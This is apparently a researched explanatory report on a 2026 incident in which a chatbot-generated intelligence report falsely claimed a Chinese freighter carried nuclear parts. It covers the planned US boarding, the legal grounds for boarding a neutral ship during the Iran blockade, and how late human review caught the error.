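The Pentagon's case for speed starts with the amount of data. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM before Cooper, has said that US operations in Afghanistan could move only as fast as forces could gather and analyze data. He said CENTCOM later built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reported. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Aaron McLean, the network's national security analyst, gave the example of missile defense, where hundreds of drones and missiles may arrive within a few hours and no human team could decide in time which to intercept.

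Fentanyl smuggling is a closer parallel to cargo screening. Fortune (2024) reported that a Silicon Valley contractor had used AI to analyze unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, with much better results than human analysts got alone. Intelligence officials were more wary of the generative models that came later. The CIA's then chief technology officer suggested treating them like a "crazy, drunk friend".

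The other main argument is competition with China. Officials told CNN that the US could not risk falling behind in case it one day had to fight China or another adversary that used AI better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that people in the Trump administration had responded to calls to slow AI development in general by raising a similar concern about China, fearing the loss of a lead they put at roughly six months. But having better models than China doesn't require analysts to send out a model's answers unchecked.

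One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and another complained of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian or friendly deaths, as quoted in Brittiney V's newsletter. According to Geo News, sources also warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI-generated conclusions without enough checking, and said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The summaries of CNN's article give no number or examples of these similar errors, so it is hard to tell whether the false report was a rare error or an unusually dangerous case of a common one.

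Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. He also told Lyngaas that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI was involved. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The Decoder quoted his comments in an article about the school strike in Iran.

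Shanahan also said the targeting career field had withered so much over two decades of counterterrorism that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. If there is a similar shortage of people who check intelligence about ships, faster software will make it worse by giving them more claims to verify.

Other critics have broader concerns. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in military information systems may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. The article is about nuclear weapons decisions, but the false report fits its description well. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, from June 2026, objects that AI is speeding up military attacks in ways that threaten accountability. Separately, Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence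 Surveillance* that using language models for foreign surveillance erodes rules protecting Americans' civil liberties.

Slower methods can also produce false cargo claims. In 1993, before chatbots, US intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese freighter Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran.

There is much less reason to act quickly against a merchant ship than against incoming missiles. A freighter traveling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in a day, and a patrol aircraft can easily track it. US forces could probably have followed the Chinese ship for several hours while somebody reread the intercepts. They would have had less time if it was about to enter a port or neutral waters, but nobody has disclosed where it was.

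## How does the US military board a ship, and how far had this operation got?

When officials found the chatbot's mistake, armed personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship and military planes were in the air. That could mean a team was minutes from boarding, or it could describe a much earlier stage, because US forces do a lot of work before anyone goes near the other vessel.

The general sequence of a boarding is public. *JP 3-32*, the US military's doctrine for joint maritime operations, covers interceptions in a few pages. It treats them mainly as a peacetime way to enforce sanctions. Wartime searches have a different legal basis but look much the same in practice. CENTCOM also published press releases, photographs and videos of several boardings near Iran in spring 2026.

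### Tracking and approval

A boarding starts with finding a ship and tracking it, which can take weeks. In February 2026, about two weeks before the war with Iran, US forces boarded the Veronica III in the Indian Ocean for defying Trump's quarantine. Parashuraman (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Boards Vessel Defying Trump's Quarantine* that the forces had tracked the ship there from the Caribbean.

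US forces may still seize a ship that evades a first interception. The tanker Marinera evaded one near Venezuela, but US forces pursued it for thousands of miles and seized it in the North Atlantic, according to the ship-tracking company Windward.

Patrol planes and drones do much of the tracking. The Navy's P-8, a jet based on the Boeing 737, can watch a ship for hours and photograph its deck from a distance.

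Under *JP 3-32*, the president approves US participation in interceptions, the defense secretary authorizes the forces, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff picks the regional command that will carry them out. These decisions normally cover a whole campaign, so once the blockade had begun, CENTCOM presumably didn't have to ask the White House about each freighter.

This ship may have been an exception. Under the doctrine, other government departments can help decide how to respond to some threats at sea. Ships carrying terrorists or related material that poses an imminent threat fall into a separate category, which needs the president's authorization. Nobody has said whether officials put the supposed nuclear cargo in that category, or how high the decision went.

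Further down the chain of command, the officer commanding interceptions in an area authorizes each boarding. This officer chooses the boarding team, the supporting ships and aircraft, and a search-and-rescue team, and gives them the available intelligence. The officer can run the boarding directly or appoint an on-scene commander, who watches the suspect ship, directs the forces and "decides whether to go ahead with the mission or abort".

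If the planners followed this procedure, the boarding team would have heard about the nuclear parts from its own commanders in its briefing. By then the claim would have been two or three steps removed from the chatbot.

The doctrine also requires commanders to weigh the danger of boarding a ship whose crew may resist against the benefits of catching it. The false report would have distorted that judgment, because risking lives looks much more reasonable if a few crates are believed to hold parts for a nuclear weapon rather than machinery.

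### Closing in

Getting ships into position usually takes hours. A destroyer steaming at 30 knots needs a little over six hours to close a gap of 100 nautical miles on a freighter doing 14. The last part is much quicker by helicopter, which covers 50 nautical miles in about 23 minutes at 130 knots.

The boarding team can use the slow part of the operation to study the ship's layout, check weapons and rehearse. This all counts as "preparing to board", even though the ship's crew may not yet know anyone is interested in them.

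A warship's crew normally radios a merchant ship before sending anyone aboard. They ask for details such as its name, last port, destination and cargo, and may order it to stop or turn around. Under *JP 3-32*, a naval commander can issue the questions in advance, along with the criteria for diverting a ship and the share of the cargo to search on each type of vessel. During the blockade, most encounters ended with the radio call because the merchant crew obeyed.

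On 19 April, the destroyer USS Spruance intercepted the Touska, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship heading for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas at 17 knots, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel Attempting to Enter Iranian Port, Violate Blockade* (2026). After the crew did not comply with repeated warnings over six hours, the Americans told them to leave the engine room and disabled the ship's propulsion. CENTCOM's *U.S. Marines Board M/V Touska* (2026) describes how Marines from the amphibious assault ship USS Tripoli then arrived by helicopter and descended onto the ship on ropes.

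Forces sometimes skip the radio call and rely on surprise, which gives a crew less time to throw cargo overboard or lock themselves in. Commanders who believed a ship was smuggling nuclear parts would have had a reason to choose surprise, but no source has said which approach they planned.

### Getting aboard

A team can approach in small, fast boats and climb the ship's side. Students in a Navy boarding course described in the service's magazine, All Hands, begin on a narrow metal ladder about 30 feet high that sways in the breeze. Seapower's *MSPF Conducts Maritime Interception Operations During ARMEUX* (2025) shows Marines practicing the approach by boarding a Navy support ship from inflatable boats in the Atlantic.

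US forces commonly treat boarding a ship without its crew's help as a job for specialists if the deck is more than 25 feet above the waterline. A large freighter's deck can easily be higher than that, especially when a light load makes the ship ride high in the water.

Alternatively, a helicopter hovers over the deck while the team slides down a thick rope, a method called fast-roping. It gets people onto a tall or moving ship quickly, but the helicopter has to hold its position over people who may be armed. A second helicopter often circles nearby with a marksman or machine gun to protect the team. Fighter jets or armed drones can cover the team from farther away, while a patrol plane keeps watching for other vessels.

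The boarding method depends partly on the crew. In a compliant boarding, the crew stops and may put down a ladder. In a noncompliant boarding, the crew refuses to cooperate, perhaps by keeping up speed, but doesn't fight. In an opposed boarding, the crew actively resists or the team expects it to. *JP 3-32* warns that a compliant boarding can quickly turn into one of the other types, and it calls for specially trained forces for helicopter boardings when the crew is uncooperative.

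Special operations forces have traditionally done the hardest boardings, and NATO's maritime doctrine, *AJP-3.1*, lists opposed boardings among their tasks. But a Navy instructor told All Hands that the Navy began training ordinary sailors for noncompliant boardings because the work was taking up so much of the special forces' time. So the team preparing to act on the false report could have been Marines or sailors, even though a special operations analyst wrote it.

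Once on deck, the team normally goes to the bridge first, because whoever holds it controls the ship's course and radio. Others secure the engine room and gather the crew in one place. The search begins when the team knows where everybody is.

### The Blue Star III and the search

The boarding of the Blue Star III on 28 April is the best documented of the blockade's boardings that ended in the ship's release. CENTCOM's *Marines board M/V Blue Star III* (2026), a captioned photograph, shows Marines of the 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit leaving the Tripoli to board it. Their helicopters took off around dawn and put a squad on top of the cargo containers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Marines board cargo ship suspected of running Iran blockade* (2026), which describes a video of the operation. The newspaper places the boarding in the Persian Gulf, but CENTCOM's *U.S. Marines Board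 M/V Blue Star III* (2026) places it in the Arabian Sea, which makes more sense for a ship sailing from Pakistan to Oman.

The Associated Press noted that the military didn't explain why it suspected the ship. The ship's history may have been a factor. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Troops Search Containership Suspected of Violating Iran Blockade* (2026) reports that the ship was on the Comoros register until 2024 and that in 2021 it claimed the flags of both Tanzania and the South Pacific island nation of Niue.

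The ship was also easy to search, because it could carry only 215 standard containers and the pictures show just a few on board. More importantly, the Marines wanted to know where it was going. To find out, they could check the voyage plan and the ship's papers and question the captain.

A team on the Chinese ship would have had to find out what was in the cargo, which is much harder. If it was a container ship, many of the containers could have been stacked too tightly for anyone to open their doors at sea. Radiation detectors might not have helped, because many parts for a nuclear program, such as pumps and unused centrifuge components, aren't radioactive. The searchers could have opened many crates of ordinary machinery without being sure they had looked in the right place.

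For the same reason, a boarding might not have cleared up the error within an hour or so. Finding no nuclear parts in the first 20 containers would not have proved that there were none in the rest.

### Other ways a boarding can end

The Blue Star III was the first ship boarded during the blockade that US forces did not take into custody, according to the Associated Press. Later, in May, Marines boarded the Celestial Sea, an Iranian-flagged tanker, in the Gulf of Oman. Military Times' *US Marines board and redirect Iranian-flagged tanker amid ongoing blockade* reports that the Marines searched the tanker and made it change course.

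After seizing a ship, the military has to decide what to do with it. Following the boarding of the tanker Tifani in April, a defense official told Finley and colleagues that the military would make that decision within four days. The options included towing the ship to the United States or handing it over to another country.

The Tifani was one of several tankers that US forces boarded in the Indian Ocean that spring. The US Indo-Pacific Command (USINDOPACOM, 2026) announced on 4 June that its forces had boarded another, the Davina, overnight. It described the ship as sanctioned and stateless but did not say how the team got aboard. Lawyers for the U.S. Seventh Fleet (2026), the Navy's main force in the western Pacific and Indian Ocean, wrote that the tankers in these cases had used false registrations, shell companies, manipulated transponder signals and ship-to-ship cargo transfers.

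Those tankers were boarded mainly because of their identity, which officials could check beforehand by asking a registry whether it recognized the ship or by comparing its transponder track with satellite images. The plan to board the Chinese ship was based on its supposed cargo, which nobody could see from outside. Confirming the ship's identity would therefore not have shown that the report was false.

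### The ship from China in late 2025

The closest known parallel is the special forces raid on a ship carrying Chinese-made parts to Iran. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, reported that the raid took place in November 2025 and that the goods were dual-use, with both civilian and military applications.

The team boarded the ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka. Ward reported for Reuters, in *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*, that US forces destroyed the shipment and let the ship continue. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) adds that they took only part of the cargo, reportedly including spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make guided missiles more accurate. Officials didn't name the ship, but The Maritime Executive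 said it was probably the MV Honestar.

This raid may have made the planned boarding look more manageable than it was. Both operations involved a suspicious cargo, a Chinese connection and a special operations command. An officer who remembered the November raid might have expected another short one in which the team took a few boxes and left, but that plan depends on knowing which boxes to take. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Forces Board Vessel in Indian Ocean, Seize Cargo Bound for Iran* reports that a US official told the New York Times that the United States had been tracking the November shipment since it left China. In the spring there were no nuclear parts to find, so a team with the same plan would have had no obvious point at which to stop looking.

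The raid also stayed out of the news until 12 December, at least 12 days after it happened, so it is not surprising that a canceled boarding remained secret for months.

### How close was the team?

Commanders can stop a boarding operation at any point before the first person reaches the deck. Before takeoff, they only have to cancel the order. After takeoff, they can recall the aircraft by radio, and turning around is routine for the crews. Helicopters don't carry enough fuel to circle for long while commanders review the intelligence, but they can land and try again later.

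A boarding becomes harder to call off unnoticed as the team approaches the ship. A crew ordered to stop knows that the US Navy is interested in its ship and will probably tell the shipowner, and a crew that has seen armed helicopters turn away at the last minute will certainly do so. Once the first Marine or sailor lands on deck, the commander can still withdraw the team, but the boarding has already happened.

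At least four different situations fit the phrases "preparing to board" and "in the air", which Slashdot reproduced from CNN's article:

| Situation | What the armed personnel were doing | What the planes could have been doing | What the Chinese crew would have known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking and planning | Getting equipment and briefings, perhaps far from the ship | Following the ship from a distance | Probably nothing |
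| Closing in | Waiting on a warship as it caught up | Watching the ship, or moving into position to protect the team | Perhaps that a warship or plane was nearby |
| Radio contact | Waiting while the warship questioned the crew or ordered them to stop | Watching the crew's response, with armed aircraft ready | That the US Navy was interested in them |
| Final approach | Riding in aircraft or boats toward the ship | Carrying the team or covering it | Possibly nothing until the last few minutes |

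Two CENTCOM operations show how wide the range is. If somebody had called back the Marines as they left the Tripoli for the Blue Star III, a witness could truthfully have said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were in the air. A witness could probably have said the same during the six hours when the Spruance was warning the Touska, though a boarding was still some way off and the Iranian crew could have prevented the shooting by turning around.

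CNN also reported that officials found the error "only just before the planned operation". This suggests one of the later situations but isn't conclusive, because the sources may have dated the operation from the team's takeoff, the order for the ship to stop or the boarding itself. The Maritime Executive wrote that the halt came "before any action on the water occurred". Taken literally, that would rule out boats on their way to the ship, but the phrase comes from a retelling of CNN's article and may only mean that nobody boarded.

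We can't tell much from the word "planes" about how far the operation had got, either. Patrol planes and fighter jets can't lower a team onto a ship, but the V-22 Osprey can. It takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane, and both the Marines and Air Force special operations units use it. So the planes could have been carrying the boarding team, or they could have been watching the ship while the team was still preparing to leave.

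Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the military stopped before any of them were on the ship. Those two points are reasonably firm, but how far the operation got between them is less certain.

A radio call to the ship would be the easiest step for an outsider to confirm. Warships usually make first contact on channel 16, the open channel that merchant crews monitor for distress calls, so other ships nearby could have heard it. Nobody is known to have come forward with a recording, but without the ship's name or the date, a crew that heard such a call could not have connected it with this operation.

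## On what legal ground could US forces have boarded a Chinese ship?

CNN's sources did not name a legal ground for the planned boarding. Under the law of the sea, which applies in peacetime, US forces had almost no legal way to board a ship registered in China without China's permission. They would have had a reasonable case under the law of naval warfare, which gives a country at war extra rights over other countries' merchant ships, but only if the ship or its cargo was heading for Iran.

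### Permission from the flag state or the captain

Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state sole authority over a ship on the high seas, apart from a few exceptions in treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts the convention's navigation rules as customary law. The rule also covers the waters between 12 and 200 nautical miles from a coast, which include most of the sea near Iran.

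A flag state can let another country's forces board its ships. China did something similar in 1993, when it agreed to an inspection of the Yinhe in a Saudi port. But asking Beijing for permission would have removed the element of surprise, and nobody has reported that Washington asked.

If the ship was Chinese-owned but flew another country's flag, the US needed that country's permission, not China's, and might have got it quickly. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* points to boarding agreements that the US has signed with Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, where many foreign owners register their ships. The agreements belong to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction that China never joined, and they cover the kind of cargo described in the false report. Under the agreement with Liberia,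 the US has to ask for permission, but it can board if it gets no answer within two hours.

The captain might also have agreed to a boarding. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, a captain's consent is enough for US forces to board a ship, but not to seize anything or arrest anyone. Some countries don't think a captain can waive the flag state's rights, and consent given with armed helicopters overhead would be easy to challenge.

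### The right of visit

Article 110 of the convention lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without permission if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it really has the same nationality as the warship. The article doesn't list carrying parts for a nuclear weapon as a ground for boarding.

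US forces boarded ships that spring on the ground that the ships lacked nationality. The Pentagon called the boarding of the Tifani a "right-of-visit maritime interdiction", and lawyers for the U.S. Seventh Fleet cited Article 110 for the other tankers that its forces boarded. Those ships had false or doubtful registrations. If a ship was on China's register, a check with the registry would have confirmed its nationality, and US forces could not have boarded it on this ground. They could have used the same ground to board a Chinese-owned ship with a false flag.

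The right of visit is also poorly suited to finding cargo. A warship may send an officer to check the ship's documents, and may examine the ship further only if suspicion remains. In December 2002, Spanish forces working with the US stopped the So San, a freighter flying no flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles on board. The US found no clear legal authority to seize the missiles, so it let the ship deliver them to Yemen.

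Lawyers disagree about what a navy may do once it has shown that a ship is stateless. The Seventh Fleet's lawyers think the boarding country may then apply its own law to the ship, within the limits of international law. *Beyond the Blockaded Area*, an article on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, argues that statelessness can justify the boarding but does not by itself justify enforcing one country's sanctions afterwards.

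US sanctions would not have been a legal ground for boarding the ship if it was properly registered. The notice of 16 April claimed a wartime right to search any ship under US sanctions, but both Just Security and EJIL:Talk! reject the idea that a country's own sanctions let it board foreign ships on the high seas.

### UN measures on Iran

The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iran might cover a nuclear cargo, but governments disagree about whether they are in force. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council banned the supply of uranium enrichment equipment and related goods to Iran. It lifted most of those measures under the 2015 nuclear deal but kept a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and they and the United States hold that the old resolutions came back into force at the end of September. China, Russia and Iran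 deny this, arguing that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback because they had not followed the deal's own steps for settling disputes.

Even if the US is right about snapback, it would have needed China's permission to board a Chinese-registered ship. The strictest of the restored resolutions, Resolution 1929 of 2010, says that countries may request inspections on the high seas "with the consent of the flag State".

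The resolution is more useful in port because it calls on countries to inspect suspicious cargo for Iran on their own territory and requires them to seize any banned goods they find. A country that accepted snapback could have searched the ship during any stop at its ports. Just Security also cites Resolution 1540 of 2004, which calls the spread of nuclear weapons a threat to peace, but that resolution doesn't authorize anyone to board a ship either.

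### Searching neutral ships in wartime

In an armed conflict between countries, a warship may stop a neutral country's merchant ship and search it without asking the flag state. China was neutral in the war with Iran, so this right of visit and search could apply to a ship on its register. It would equally apply to a Chinese-owned ship registered in Panama.

Much of the modern law is set out in two manuals by groups of experts, the San Remo Manual of 1994 and the Newport Manual of 2023, neither of which is a treaty. *Blockade and Capture*, a note by the law firm Chalos & Co on the seizure of the Touska, explains that the San Remo rules allow the search of a neutral ship only outside neutral waters and only on reasonable grounds for suspecting that it is liable to capture, for instance because it is carrying contraband.

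Goods count as contraband only if they are on their way to the enemy. Raina (2026), in *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare*, argues that the US therefore cannot use contraband law against oil leaving Iran. The Chinese ship's supposed cargo would have fit the rule much better, if it was going to Iran. Using contraband law against the ship would also have been new. Raina noted on 2 June that the US had not yet seized a vessel specifically under the contraband notice.

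The route could also have mattered if the ship was bound for Dubai or Karachi and someone else was to carry the parts on to Iran. Under the London Declaration of 1909, which was never ratified but still influences this area of law, a navy could capture absolute contraband on an indirect route like this, but could capture conditional contraband only if the ship carrying it was going to unload it in enemy territory. The US notice listed machinery as conditional contraband.

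The San Remo and Newport manuals say the two world wars ended this distinction, which would help the US. Raina thinks the point is much less settled.

Conditional contraband must also be linked to the enemy's military or government. Under the US notice, machinery was liable to capture if circumstances indicated an "intended military end-use". Parts for a nuclear weapons program meet that test almost by definition, but pumps for a water plant don't. The legal case for a search would therefore have depended heavily on the claim that the chatbot got wrong.

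None of this would have meant that the shipowner had broken the law of neutrality. Raina explains that neutral merchants may carry contraband, but at their own risk.

### The blockade

The blockade applied to ships based on their destination, whatever their cargo. If the Chinese ship was heading for an Iranian port after 13 April without permission, US forces could have stopped it even if its cargo was harmless. The false report might have been why they noticed the ship, but they wouldn't have needed it as a legal ground.

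The blockade gave US forces no legal ground to board the ship if it was heading for a country other than Iran. Lawfare states the general rule that a blockade cannot impede neutral ships sailing between neutral ports. *A Blockade by the Book* (2026), on the blog Opinio Juris, argues that the exemption for non-Iranian ports kept the US operation lawful, because without it the US would have been closing an international strait. US forces respected that exemption when they released the Blue Star III.

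CENTCOM's declared blockade also covered only the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea east of the Strait of Hormuz. Raina points out that the London Declaration allows capture only in the area where the blockading warships operate, and rejects Hegseth's announcement on 24 April that the blockade had gone "global". CNN gave the location only as "the Middle East", which also includes the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, both outside the declared area. A search for contraband would not have been limited to that area.

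### Was the US still at war?

Both wartime grounds require an armed conflict. One clearly existed in March, and Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* treats the fighting as an international armed conflict. But the US had not yet published its contraband list, which the San Remo rules require before a country captures neutral ships for carrying contraband. By late April the US had published the list, but a ceasefire was in force, which weakened the argument that the armed conflict was continuing.

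Jason Chuah, a law professor, told Finley and colleagues that the US position was that the conflict "never fully switched off". On that view, the US could keep enforcing a blockade and using limited force at sea. This is fairly orthodox, since a ceasefire normally suspends fighting without ending the armed conflict. *The ‘US blockade’ of Iran*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, makes legality depend on a declared state of war. That test seems too strict, because governments rarely declare war now and lawyers generally ask whether an armed conflict exists in fact.

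The Trump administration weakened its own argument, though, by making two claims that are hard to reconcile. According to Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, the administration acknowledged that a blockade is a use of force but also claimed that hostilities had ended when the ceasefire began.

Chuah said Iran treated the ceasefire as a pause in all hostile acts. Iran's mission to the UN asked the Security Council to condemn the seizure of the Touska and its crew. Chuah thought that if the ceasefire suspended the right to use force, seizing ships would be very hard to reconcile with the UN Charter.

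A Chinese objection came from SCSPI, a Beijing research group that follows military activity in the South China Sea. SCSPI's *Why the U.S. “Blockade” of Iran Lacks Legal Foundation* argues that neutral ships keep their right to pass through the Strait of Hormuz in wartime and that a blockade must not cut off neutral ports. This is a good objection to Trump's first announcement, which covered all traffic through the strait, but a weaker one to CENTCOM's narrower order.

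A more fundamental objection rests on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. The Just Security article on that ban argues that the whole war, including the blockade, was unlawful. It adds that even in a lawful war, self-defense against Iran would not justify force against the ships of countries that had done nothing to provoke it. The Charter allows force in self-defense or with Security Council authorization, but it has no exception for enforcing a blockade.

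The US has made a similar argument. In 1987, after an Iranian missile hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged tanker, the US destroyed an Iranian oil platform and called it self-defense. It later told the International Court of Justice that the attack on the ship had justified its response. The court did not decide whether an attack on one merchant ship is an attack on its flag state, and it was not persuaded that this incident and others like it amounted to an armed attack on the US. Still, if US forces had fired on a Chinese-registered ship, China could have cited the US argument.

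A boarding without gunfire is a less clear case than a missile strike. But if the crew refuses to stop, the legal ground for the boarding affects how much force is lawful. According to the Newport Manual, a neutral ship that refuses an order to stop or actively resists a search can become a lawful target. According to EJIL:Talk!, any force used in peacetime law enforcement must be necessary, reasonable and proportionate.

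### How the answer changes with the missing facts

The peacetime grounds for boarding depend heavily on the ship's flag and hardly at all on its destination or the date, while the reverse is true of the wartime grounds.

| Possible ground | Ship registered in China | Chinese-owned ship under another flag | Link to Iran | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag-state permission | Beijing had to agree | The other country had to agree, perhaps under a standing agreement | Not needed | Makes no difference |
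| Right of visit | Not available | Available if the flag seemed false | Not needed | Makes no difference |
| UN measures | Needed Beijing's permission at sea | Needed the other country's permission at sea | Cargo bound for Iran | Makes no difference in spring 2026 |
| Search for contraband | Available | Available | Cargo bound for Iran | No published list before 16 April; disputed during the ceasefire |
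| Blockade | Available | Available | Ship sailing to or from Iran | Only from 13 April; disputed because of the ceasefire |

The US would have had its strongest legal case if the ship was sailing through the Gulf of Oman to an Iranian port in late April or May. If the ship was registered in China and neither it nor its cargo was bound for Iran, the US would have had no good legal ground for boarding it in any month, even if it had really been carrying nuclear parts.

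### Did the false report give reasonable grounds?

Article 110 and the San Remo rules both require reasonable grounds for suspicion, but neither defines them. The phrase is usually read to mean specific facts that would make a sensible officer suspicious. The officer does not need proof, but does need more than a hunch or a general distrust of Chinese freighters.

Article 110 provides for boardings in which a reasonable suspicion proves unfounded, so the falsity of the report would not by itself have made a boarding unlawful. Whether the suspicion was reasonable depends on the information the US had at the time.

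An officer in the Middle East who received a standard intelligence report, with no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo, probably had reasonable grounds personally. It is harder to say that the United States did, because under the law of state responsibility the analyst and the officer both act for the same government, and passing a guess between offices adds no evidence for it. The US could have defended a search if the underlying intercepts gave some independent reason to suspect the shipment. Even if everyone involved sincerely believed the nuclear claim, the US case would have been poor if the chatbot's answer was the only support for it.

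The US would also have struggled to argue that it could not have discovered the mistake, since officials found it when they checked, using information the government presumably already had. No international court appears to have ruled on a boarding based on an AI error, so this assessment rests on general principles.

Once the recheck exposed the error, officials no longer had legal grounds to board the ship for contraband unless they had another reason to suspect its cargo. They could still have stopped the ship if it was running the blockade.

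### Compensation

If US forces had boarded under Article 110 and found nothing, the ship would have been entitled to compensation "for any loss or damage", provided it had done nothing to justify the suspicion. The United States would have owed the money even if it had acted in good faith. For a freighter held at sea while a team opened containers, compensation could have covered lost earnings, fuel, late-delivery claims and damaged cargo.

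The wartime rule is harsher on shipowners. Under Article 64 of the London Declaration, owners can claim compensation if a navy captures a ship and then releases it, or if a court rejects the capture, "unless there were good reasons" for it. A mistake based on a convincing report might count as a good reason. A neutral owner whose ship was only stopped, searched and released traditionally bore the cost of the delay. The Pentagon would therefore have had a financial reason, as well as a military one, to call the boarding a wartime search.

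A Chinese owner would have had trouble forcing the US to pay under either rule. The US is not a party to the Law of the Sea Convention, so China could not have used the convention's courts against it. Any payment would probably have depended on diplomacy. After inspectors found no chemical weapons ingredients on the Yinhe, China demanded an apology and compensation, but the US gave neither.

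## How was the error caught, and why so late?

Lillis and Cohen described the recheck in one sentence, which Slashdot reproduced. Shortly before the boarding was due to begin, officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN didn't report who these officials were, what made them look, or what they compared the report with. It also didn't mention any rule that required them to look.

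### What the recheck could have involved

CNN mentions the use of AI before the mistake about the cargo, but officials may not have discovered them in that order. If they first learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo, that alone could have prompted them to read its sources, and a line in the report disclosing the use of AI might have stopped the operation before anyone planned it. If they first noticed that the sources didn't support the claim, and then asked how it got into the report, a disclosure would have mattered less than access to the sources.

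The simplest check would have been to open the intercepts and public records that the chatbot had used. Officials could also have called the analyst or obtained the full manifest. Any of these would probably have exposed the error on the day the report went out. If new intelligence about the cargo revealed the error at the last minute, officials could not have caught it that way earlier. But CNN's wording suggests that they instead studied the existing report more closely, so they could probably have found the mistake sooner.

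They could catch the error without learning what the ship was really carrying, because they only had to see that nothing except the chatbot's answer pointed to nuclear parts.

US doctrine for airstrikes includes a step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. This step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody has said whether the planners of the boarding had a similar step, or whether the recheck was part of one.

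### Did human review work?

The halt was in one sense a success for human review. People examined the evidence before anyone used force, and someone was willing to cancel an operation that already had planes in the air, despite the risk of letting nuclear weapons parts through. The Maritime Executive called the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because officials had caught the error in time.

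But catching the error also looks a lot like luck. The claim got past the analyst, anyone who approved the report for release, and the commanders who received it, who treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive. Officials could have checked the sources before planning began, when fixing a mistake would have taken a few phone calls. If the recheck depended on one person having doubts that day, a different person on duty might have let the boarding go ahead.

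The lateness doesn't prove that the error was caught by luck, though. A senior officer may see the full case for an operation only when asked for final approval, and may routinely question the evidence then. A check at that point is late by design and leaves little time to resolve doubts.

It is hard to know how often such checks fail, because some failures would be difficult to recognize. If the team had boarded the ship, found no nuclear parts and let it go, outsiders would have seen another suspicious freighter searched and released. Even the people involved might have concluded that the crew had hidden the parts well, and so never rechecked the chatbot's answer.

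CNN's sources mentioned similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, which could support either view. If supervisors caught those errors before the reports left their offices, review was mostly working and this report was an exception. If the errors had already reached commanders, the system was relying on someone noticing them at the end.

An inspector general with access to the records could look for several kinds of evidence:

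| Evidence | What would suggest that review worked | What would suggest luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the recheck | An order or checklist required it | Someone had a hunch or happened to know the shipment |
| Timing | Staff had scheduled it before the planes took off | It began after a chance remark or a late message |
| Other operations | Officials did the same for Iranian and stateless ships | They looked only because this ship was Chinese |
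| Earlier doubts | Staff followed up on any questions | Someone questioned the cargo and nobody acted |
| Other AI errors | Offices caught most of them before distribution | Several reached commanders or led to action |

The comparison with other operations would be especially useful because a boarding with obvious diplomatic risks is likely to get extra attention from senior officials. If that attention prompted the recheck, the recheck is weak evidence of how the military would have treated the same mistake about an Iranian ship.

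Luck seems a somewhat better explanation than procedure for how the error was caught, because the military had no common standard for verifying AI-generated information and no source described the recheck as routine. A single record showing that the recheck was required would change this conclusion.

In their September letter, Senators Warner, Reed and Coons demanded standards that would ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", as IANS quoted it. No review process can guarantee that, so a more realistic aim would be to make sure someone reads the sources before a report can trigger an operation.

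### What research suggests about the analyst

Several recent studies help explain why a person might accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. In January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer.

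In the first experiment, people using the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In the other two experiments, the researchers added time pressure, or payments and feedback for correct answers. These changed the scores, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered people's accuracy.

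The confidence result suggests that many people who accepted a wrong answer probably thought it was right, which is also the most likely explanation for the analyst's behavior. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* instead summarizes this research as showing that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

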